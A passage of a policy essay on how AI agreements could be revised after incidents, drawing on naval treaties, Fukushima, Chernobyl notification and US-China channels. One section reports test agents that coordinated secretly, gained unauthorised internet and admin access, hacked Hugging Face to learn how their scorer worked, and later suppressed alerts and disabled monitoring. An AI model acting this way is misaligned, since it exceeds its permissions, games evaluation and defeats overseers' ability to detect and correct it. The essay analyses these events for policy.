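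Governments can accept being outvoted on a number more easily when they know that the vote cannot change anything else. An AI treaty could let the parties adjust the training cap, the size of cluster that owners must declare and the frequency of inspections by vote, but require ratification for any new restriction on research.

The voting rule would be harder to copy. China and the United States are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on how much compute they may use, and if both keep a veto, a two-thirds rule changes little. The procedure is also slow for AI. It takes a year, with six months' notice before the meeting and six months afterwards, and in that time the compute needed for a given capability would fall threefold even at the low estimate. A treaty could shorten both periods, or let tighter limits apply provisionally.

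### The escalator clause of 1936

The 1936 London Naval Treaty, formally the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, is a useful precedent because its members relied on two triggers and both were activated. Its signatories, however, declared that none of its provisions should be a precedent for any future treaty.

In the 1936 London Naval Treaty, the United States, France and Britain, with several of its dominions and India, agreed to build no battleship larger than 35,000 tons or with guns larger than 14 inches. Japan and Italy had belonged to the earlier Washington treaty but did not sign the new one. If either failed to accept the gun limit by April 1937 at the latest, the limit would automatically rise to 16 inches. Documents listed by the US State Department's Office of the Historian record Japan's refusal, and the limit rose without a conference.

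Under the escalator clause, Article 25, if an outside power authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, each member could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, and the members had to consult to keep the departure as small as possible. After three months, each member was free to act unless they had agreed otherwise, but it still had to give the others the details of each new ship before laying its keel.

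By early 1938 the members had heard reports that Japan was building battleships over the limit. Britain asked Japan for information and assurances on 5 February. Japan was not obliged to answer, and Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told the British Parliament that it had refused a week after the request (Hansard, 1938).

The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull (1938), privately admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any outside power had broken the limits. He would have preferred to use Article 26, which covered other changes in circumstances but only let a member alter its building programme for the year. Later that month, he gave way and proposed wording that said the members had "no alternative" but to accept the reports, since Japan would not say what it was building. Britain and the United States both invoked the clause on those grounds. France would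 not do so unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons, according to the Waikato Times' *Navy Strength* (1938).

The consultation restrained the United States, which had wanted no upper limit on ships or guns. On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that raised the ship limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. In a statement recorded in Hansard, the First Lord of the Admiralty said that Britain had wanted a lower figure but could not get agreement on one. Britain announced that it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany accepted similar terms the same day, and the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records that Italy joined in December.

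The trigger kept the treaty in force and gave the members a new common limit within three months, although that limit was almost 30 per cent higher. War broke out fourteen months later, so nobody can tell how long it would have lasted. The treaty's weakness was that its drafters had made a forbidden ship the trigger without saying what would count as proof, and the members ended up treating silence as proof. An AI treaty will face the same problem with outside states that refuse inspections. Its drafters could make an unanswered request for information a separate trigger that allows a smaller response than a confirmed breach would.

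They could also copy the exclusion in Article 26, under which a member could not treat another member's shipbuilding within the limits as a change of circumstances. In an AI treaty, the same rule would stop a state from demanding new terms merely because its rival had made good use of its permitted compute.

### Revision in current AI texts

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, carries a version of the MIRI treaty. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law. Under Article XIV, the treaty's technical secretariat can change definitions and methods of implementation in the articles on training limits, chips and research with a majority vote of the Executive Council. Changes to an article's purpose or to the voting rules need an amendment. At least a third of the members must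 support considering an amendment, and it then passes only if nobody votes against it. If the Council recommends the change, it passes unless a member objects within 90 days.

This is close to the Montreal division but draws the line less clearly. The Montreal Protocol lists what members can adjust, while the MIRI drafters rely on a distinction between an article's methods and its purpose. A government could describe a tenfold increase in the cap as a change to either. The drafters also set no limit on how much one vote can change a number. If Hart and Moore are right, each state would then feel entitled to a great deal. Scher and colleagues defend leaving the decision to a small group because the agreement can then respond more quickly. That is a good reason to let the Council set the numbers, but it doesn't explain why their range should be unlimited.

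Amendments would be very hard to pass. If a treaty has 100 members and each is 99 per cent likely to let a proposal through, the chance that nobody objects is only 37 per cent.

The article's only trigger is a review conference held three years after the treaty takes effect and every three years after that. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 27-fold between conferences, so the treaty would depend on the Council acting in the meantime. The technical body's tests would give the Council evidence, but no result would oblige it to act. The drafters have already chosen what to test and who tests it, and they could turn the tests into a trigger by adding a threshold and a fallback.

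The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) works differently, because companies sign it individually to help them comply with the AI Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who chaired the working groups behind its safety chapter, put their ideas on review and adaptation in an appendix to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The appendix made recommendations to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Office will review the Code at least every two years and can issue guidance to clarify its concepts. It will invite signatories to sign any updated text, and they can withdraw at any time. Some commentators wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases.

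The Code sets a faster review trigger for each company's own safety framework, which explains how the company will assess and reduce serious risks. According to the law firm Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, a company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after releasing the model, and whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or will do so. An incident can therefore oblige a company to re-examine its safeguards without giving it a chance to renegotiate the Code. The main weakness is that the company itself usually decides whether it has reasonable grounds.

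A company that dislikes an update to the Code can refuse to sign it, whereas a Montreal Protocol adjustment also binds countries that voted against it. But the company still has to comply with the AI Act, so it gains much less by leaving the Code than a state would by leaving a treaty.

### How often a trigger should go off

A review trigger that is met too often makes an agreement unstable. If qualifying incidents happen independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*λt*). With an average of four a year, each reopening every term, the chance of going two years without one is e^(−8), or about 0.03 per cent. If a higher threshold reduces the average to one every five years (*λ* = 0.2), the chance rises to e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent.

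The AI Risk Repository's figure for 2025 is about one incident a day, or 370 a year. To reduce that to 0.2 a year, a treaty would have to exclude all but one in 1,850 incidents. Real incidents also come in clusters, since one flaw can affect many systems at once. Clustering makes quiet periods more likely at the same average rate, but the reviews that do occur would come in quick succession.

With a high threshold, the parties miss warnings. Suppose one of the four incidents each year reveals a real fault in the treaty, such as a kind of training that inspectors cannot see, but only one in five of these revealing incidents does enough damage to pass the higher threshold. The parties would then miss an average of 0.8 revealing incidents a year, with an 80 per cent chance of missing at least one over two years. In just over half of all two-year periods, they would miss at least one and hold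 no review. An AI system that escapes its controls but is caught before doing harm may expose the same fault that a later system will use, yet a trigger based on damage would not start a review.

Counting incidents recovers some of these warnings. The parties could leave the threshold for a single incident high and add a review whenever ten smaller ones occur in a calendar year. If the average stays at four a year, chance would trigger this review in fewer than one year in a hundred. If the average triples to 12, the review would be triggered in about three years out of four, but if it doubles to eight, in only 28 per cent of years.

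The parties could also limit what less serious incidents can reopen. Each of the four that occur in a year might require the technical body to review the inspection rule that failed, with power to tighten that rule but change nothing else. Only a serious incident, which occurs once in five years, would reopen the cap. Someone would still have to classify each incident, probably within days and with incomplete evidence, and a government that wanted to reopen the cap would have a strong reason to call it serious.

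## How an incident becomes a demand to change the terms

Most agreements have no trigger precise enough to settle which terms an incident reopens, so the parties have to argue about it afterwards, when they are alarmed and know only part of what happened.

### From event to demand

An incident usually changes beliefs about the risk first, and those beliefs can diverge even when everyone accepts the same facts. Suppose two governments are judging whether AI companies can contain their models during tests. Both think that a public escape has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given year if containment is poor and a 5 per cent chance if it is good. Before any escape, one government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that containment is poor, and the other thinks there is a 2 per cent chance. If an escape then happens, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new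 evidence, raises the first government's estimate to 71 per cent and the second's to 17 per cent. The gap between them grows from 18 percentage points to 54. The first government will probably want new terms, which the second may consider unnecessary.

After an incident, people who had no say in the original agreement also get a hearing. Researchers, campaigners or smaller states may have objected for years without much effect. Now legislators invite them to testify and reporters call them, and many already have a proposal prepared.

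An incident also shifts bargaining power. A party that always disliked the terms can now threaten to leave and expect some public sympathy. The party responsible for the incident finds it harder to refuse new terms, especially if it would lose more than the others if the agreement collapsed.

What people demand after an incident depends on what they blame for it. The natural remedy for one company's carelessness is to punish it under the existing rules, but if any company could have had the same accident, the rules look inadequate. A company accused of negligence therefore has a reason to describe its accident as an industry-wide problem, even though this invites regulation of everyone.

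### When attention changes the rules

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied such incidents as "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a potential focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. Officials and companies therefore cannot prepare their explanation before their critics hear the news. Birkland compared the American response to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that similar levels of attention led to very different results.

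The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, partly about whether federal law should override stricter state laws. Environmental groups were well organised, draft bills already existed, and pictures of oil-covered birds made the industry's position hard to defend. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill, and it left states free to impose stricter liability.

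The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant got just as much attention, but the people who worked on nuclear policy were already divided into hostile camps, and each side used the accident to support its existing views. Critics saw proof that reactors were dangerous, while the industry pointed out that the containment building had held. Regulators tightened their rules, but Congress passed nothing comparable to the oil law.

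Birkland found that organised groups of seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to press for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so the hearings afterwards dealt mostly with how well the government had delivered relief.

*Lessons of Disaster* (2006) examines when governments learn from disasters, including in aviation security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put airport screening under federal control in about ten weeks. Experts had known about the weaknesses in screening for years. An event is most likely to change the rules when an organised group already has a solution and its opponents can no longer block it. New rules are weak evidence of learning, though, because legislators may adopt a proposal that is ready even if it doesn't address what went wrong.

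All these cases come from American domestic politics, where a majority can impose a rule on a company that objects. Parties to a treaty can usually refuse new terms.

### Stricter terms, looser terms and other grievances

A party may ask for stricter terms because an incident exposed a danger that the current terms don't cover. The other parties can test this demand by asking whether the proposed rule would have prevented the incident or revealed it sooner.

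A party may instead ask for looser terms because it no longer trusts a rival. Britain and the United States did this in 1938, when they raised the limit on battleships after Japan refused to say what it was building. The same incident may lead others to ask for stricter terms. If inspectors find a secret data centre, one government may want more inspections and another may want permission to build its own. More inspections would often meet both concerns, but only if the second government's stated reason is its real one.

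Some parties use an incident to raise unrelated grievances. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it complained about Western support for Ukraine and said that British and French nuclear weapons had to be taken into account. The treaty covered neither issue. Such grievances can be reasonable, but changing the inspection rules won't resolve them, so the parties do better to negotiate them separately.

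### Fukushima and the amendment that failed

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. In response, Switzerland asked for stricter terms in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty covering civil nuclear power plants. Its parties report on the safety of their plants and question one another's reports at meetings every three years. The treaty provides for no inspectors or penalties.

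The Swiss proposal would have added a paragraph to Article 18, on design and construction. It would have required plants to be built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination of the surrounding land. Owners of existing plants would have had to identify and carry out suitable improvements to meet the same objectives. At the review meeting in spring 2014, the parties voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference.

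When the conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, the United States and Russia were among the opponents of the proposed amendment. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave the parties under unequal obligations. They had a point, because under Article 32 an amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties ratify it, and then binds only the parties that ratified it. Cost probably mattered too, since countries with many old reactors would have had the most to upgrade.

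The parties dropped the amendment and instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which isn't legally binding. The declaration keeps the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing ones, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable", which leaves each country a lot of discretion. The parties also agreed to report on these principles at their reviews, starting in 2017.

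Every party accepted the principles at once, without waiting for ratifications, and the members did not split into two groups with different duties. Defenders of this outcome can say that it protected the treaty, but there is little sign that the treaty was in danger, because the opponents had not threatened to leave and membership required very little of them. The treaty remained weak after the conference, with the modest improvement that countries now have to explain at each review how they are meeting a higher standard.

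In July 2014, seven months before the conference, the European Union showed that binding terms were possible by adopting a directive with a very similar safety objective for its members' nuclear plants. EU institutions already had the power to make such a rule and to take a country to court for ignoring it. The wider treaty had no institutions with these powers, so the conference could agree only to what the least willing members would accept.

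The process also took almost four years from the accident to the declaration, and a compute cap would need to be revised much sooner than that.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two investigations came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation and was published alongside a longer technical report. Staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from Redwood Research.

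According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving one another notes in an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and around then an internal team noticed the notes and the internet access. A month later, agents gained administrator rights over the service. An alert on 27 June led security staff to an agents' message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

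The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. On 8 July, agents set up a new message board and regained access to the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

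Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used publicly exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of servers, read a limited amount of private data and copied four private code repositories. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was on sale, also took part. Some agents declined to join and described the attack as unethical in their reasoning.

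The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but in their reasoning they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the ones they already had would have passed.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 20 July, after an alert about a separate intrusion into its internal systems, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI had a system for monitoring the reasoning its models write out as they work, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

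METR's investigation was limited. Three investigators spent six days on site, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It says OpenAI's redactions, apart from those the report notes, did not affect its conclusions.

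### The demands that followed

The first demands were for information. By 24 July, other AI executives were asking OpenAI for more detail on how the breach had happened (Forlini, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). A week later, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked for a briefing. In August, Representative Greg Casar led 28 members of Congress in requesting the agents' logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). OpenAI responded on 31 August by pointing to its publications. In a follow-up letter from his office, Casar called the response insufficient because the logs were still missing.

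The published investigations led to further requests. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry with 16 questions and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to OpenAI's reported restrictions on independent auditing. METR itself wanted later investigations to go further, with outsiders tracing misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judging whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, suggested making such investigations compulsory once an incident passes a set level of severity, which would be a review trigger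 as described in the previous section.

Other demands were for new rules. Two bills appeared on 23 July, two days after the announcement. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems. The FRONTIER Act would require audits, risk assessments and incident reports from leading developers, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes that it would also set uniform national standards. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft, so its sponsors had most of their solution before they could cite the breach to support it. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*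 describes a bill introduced on 10 November that would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release.

Employees added to the pressure. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that lawmakers appeared to be responding partly to him. He objected to the race between companies, which better test security at OpenAI would not slow. In his letter to OpenAI, Hawley also cited the growing number of experts warning about existential risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

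Almost all of these people wanted stricter terms, but some mixed in other concerns. When 19 House Democrats asked the Speaker for hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, they also warned that AI threatened millions of jobs, as MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports. In a letter, a group of Senate Democrats cited the breach as a reason for more federal oversight. They also complained that the administration's unpredictable approach could drive customers to Chinese models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. The senators used concern about a rival to argue for clearer rules, but others could just as easily use it to argue for weaker ones.

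### What the demands achieved

None of these bills had become law by late November. House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress also had few existing terms to reopen. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up government testing of new models, but developers take part voluntarily.

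The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have prevented the breach that its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents in structured testing. The breach began in a structured test, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. A shutdown power might still help in a future emergency.

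The FRONTIER Act met the same dispute that had delayed the oil-spill law. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, transparency and incident reporting. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, published an outline under which more protective state laws would remain in force. The timing suggests the election strengthened her bargaining position, although no revised bill had appeared a week later.

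It is hard to say how much the breach contributed to the election result. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but the poll combined the two, and data centres are a separate grievance for many people. The new majority has promised investigations, although some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a single panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

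OpenAI made the clearest new commitments. It now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with access to tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. That rule directly addresses the mistake of 27 June. The White House Accord followed two months after the breach, but it is also voluntary.

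It is less clear which demands brought this about. OpenAI agreed terms with METR on 29 July, after the executives' appeal and before Casar's letter, and it had its own reasons to prevent another breach. The members of Congress who asked for the logs did not get them. OpenAI can also change its rules whenever it likes, and the monitoring may be less reliable than the company estimates. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off.

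California filed that suit on 16 November under its existing public nuisance and unfair competition laws. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The remedy depends on who is to blame, and the two sides disagree about that. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the breach the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, while OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had met the same problem. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests gives OpenAI some support. But other companies' failures don't explain why OpenAI let its own test continue after the June alert. If California wins, OpenAI could face enforceable duties before Congress has passed any legislation.

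### The EU postpones duties without an incident

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI loosened agreed terms by delaying them. Under the AI Act of 2024, most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

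The Commission's main reason for offering a delay was that preparations were late. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and some member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had also asked for a two-year pause, and the EU was already trying to cut regulation after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on its weak competitiveness. This wider campaign for lighter rules helps to explain why the Commission offered a longer delay than the missing standards alone would have justified.

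No AI incident caused the postponement. The Commission proposed it eight months before the Hugging Face breach, and legislators had settled the text by the time OpenAI made its announcement. The breach would also have been a poor argument against the postponement, because the Omnibus left in place the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

An incident did influence another part of the law. In the weeks around New Year 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children. The public anger gave members of the European Parliament a strong argument for banning AI systems that make such images, and the final law includes a ban that applies from 2 December 2026. The same negotiation gave companies more time to meet duties they found burdensome and added a prohibition few people would oppose in public.

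The postponement passed quickly partly because, if legislators had done nothing, the high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August without the standards that companies needed to meet them. Even some supporters of the Act had reason to avoid that, and the new dates took effect six days before that deadline. Americans who wanted stricter rules after the Hugging Face breach had no such deadline. If Congress did nothing, testing would stay voluntary, which suited their opponents.

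## Warning channels and joint fact-finding after an incident

Governments can often deal with an incident under existing terms if they hear about it early and agree on what happened. Suppose an AI agent that a company is testing in one country gets into a hospital network in another. Under a well-prepared agreement, the company tells its own government within hours, and that government tells the other one the same day. Technicians from both countries exchange logs and write a single account of the breach. Until they finish, everyone keeps to the existing limits and inspections. Anything the technicians can't settle goes to named senior officials by a fixed date, and after that to the two leaders. The governments may still decide that the terms need changing, but they will have a shared account of the breach to work from.

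### What each step prevents

Prompt notice makes it less likely that a government will mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

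Suppose a government finds a foreign AI agent inside its power grid and, before hearing anything, thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. Suppose also that the other side promptly reports 90 per cent of its accidents, and that an attacker would falsely report an accident 20 per cent of the time. A notice then lowers the estimated chance of an attack to 9 per cent, and silence raises it to 77 per cent. If the other side instead reports only 30 per cent of its accidents, a notice lowers the estimate only to 22 per cent, and silence raises it only to 33 per cent. A channel is therefore much more informative when both sides use it routinely, which supports the "habit of talking" that Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to form. The drawback is that once reporting is routine, a company that is late to notice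 its own accident can make its government look guilty.

A government that receives a message over a warning channel also needs evidence, because an attacker can lie. Joint fact-finding keeps the two sides from arguing from different versions of events. It fails when the party under suspicion controls the evidence. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Soviet Union recovered the flight recorders from the sea and hid them for nine years, so the first international inquiry did not have them.

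A standstill discourages both sides from doing something they can't easily reverse, such as expelling inspectors or starting a large training run, before anyone knows the facts. But it also gives a side that is cheating more time. In Gan's main example, a follower that starts cheating a year into a pause needs 8.6 months to overtake the leader. If inspectors discover the cheating after five months, a 60-day standstill leaves the leader about seven weeks to respond. If they discover it after seven months, the follower overtakes the leader before the standstill ends. The suspected activity therefore has to stop too, which could mean switching off the data centre while inspectors examine it.

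A fixed route to political leaders keeps a warning from stalling with officials who don't pass it on. In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway that looked as if it might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase from which he could have ordered a nuclear strike. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments, and Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews.

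The other side may also refuse to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. An agreement can name the officials who must take a call and set a deadline for replying, but it can't ensure that their replies are useful.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing to other countries until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had set off radiation alarms and Swedish officials had started asking questions. Neighbouring countries lost two days in which they could have warned farmers and tested food.

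Governments then moved unusually fast. Experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that summer. States adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. If radioactive material from an accident has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety there, the state must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. The first message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The cause, the weather and the measured radiation can follow, and a state can mark information as confidential. Every member names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one open around the clock.

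The convention was agreed quickly partly because it required very little. No government had to close a reactor or accept an inspector. The Soviet Union also had a reputation to repair. Governments easily agreed to tell one another about accidents, but a generation later, after Fukushima, they could not agree on reactor safety standards.

The convention is weak because the state where an accident happens decides whether the accident matters to anyone else, and there is no penalty for staying silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

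Soviet scientists gave a long and surprisingly frank account of Chernobyl at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, but they blamed the plant's operators and played down faults in the reactor's design. The IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted this at first, but put much more of the blame on the design in a second report in 1992. In 1986, other countries had only Soviet evidence, and the Soviet Union was still running reactors of the same type.

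AI companies will find it easier to keep an accident quiet than the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl. Neighbouring countries can measure radiation that drifts over their borders, but an AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer may leave traces only in logs that its victim never reads.

### Rules for warships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed one another closely, and their crews sometimes aimed guns or flew aircraft low over the other side's decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals, and avoid simulating attacks. It did not limit how many ships either country could have or where they could sail on the high seas.

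After an incident, the two navies exchanged information through their attachés, the officers posted to each embassy. Once a year, delegations of naval officers met to review each incident. The officers understood ship handling, met in private and had no authority to bargain over anything else. The agreement ran for three years and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice.

Dangerous encounters became much less frequent, probably in part because relations improved in the early 1970s. The annual reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other contacts between the two governments broke down. But the agreement also depended on both navies wanting to avoid such encounters. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Rules about signalling could not have settled the underlying dispute, because the Soviet Union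 claimed the waters as its own and the United States insisted on its right to cross them.

China and the United States have had a similar arrangement since 1998, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, but it has been less robust. China cancelled its meetings in August 2022 to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), officials met under the agreement in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, two weeks after a separate meeting on crisis communications in Washington. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreements among American officials have slowed progress. A government that can cancel a safety channel in protest is most likely to do so just when both sides need it.

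### A private commission for doubtful cases

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed the day after the naval agreement, limited defences against long-range missiles. It also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where each side could raise suspected violations by the other. The commission, which also handled questions about the Interim Agreement on missiles, met at least twice a year in Geneva. Its proceedings stayed private unless both sides agreed to publish them.

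The commission's best-known success concerned old missile launchers, which the Soviet Union had to dismantle when it put new ones on submarines. By early 1976 it had fallen behind. Before the Americans raised the matter, Soviet officials told the commission that 41 launchers were late and promised to finish by 1 June. The Americans asked them not to begin sea trials of any more submarines with replacement launchers until they had finished. The Soviet side agreed, and it kept both promises. In effect the two sides had a notice, agreed facts and a standstill that applied only to the late party, and neither had to reopen the agreement.

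The commission did badly when the violation was large and one side would not admit it. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, far inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow missile early-warning radars. The Soviet Union insisted it was for tracking objects in space. Years of meetings did not settle the dispute, and the Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989. By then the Reagan administration had largely given up on private discussion. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained that American concerns went into the commission and disappeared.

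A government can admit a mistake more easily when the admission stays private, but legislators and allies can't tell whether a body that works in private is solving problems or hiding them. An AI commission could keep its evidence confidential and publish only how many cases it had opened, how many it had closed, and how long the rest had been waiting.

### From Geneva to a promised channel

China and the United States have talked about an emergency channel for AI since 2023, when Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed to support one during talks at Woodside, California. The first formal talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went poorly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and quickly turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials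 naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. The two governments nevertheless agreed at a summit in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but he says it showed little interest until spring 2026. Anthropic then announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from general release. Alarm in both capitals led officials to discuss reviving the emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. But Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claims. The Los Angeles Times adds that new talks could follow a familiar pattern in which China wins concessions by claiming to be behind.

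On 20 September Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. Five days later, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced the channel and a continuing dialogue. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

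The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject China has most consistently wanted to reopen. Neither government has officially explained why. One possible reason is that China had used the Geneva talks, which were about safety, to complain about chips. If chips were on the agenda, either side could also withhold a warning until it got something in return. But excluding them gives China less to gain from the dialogue, and some Chinese officials will continue to suspect that the dialogue mainly protects the American lead.

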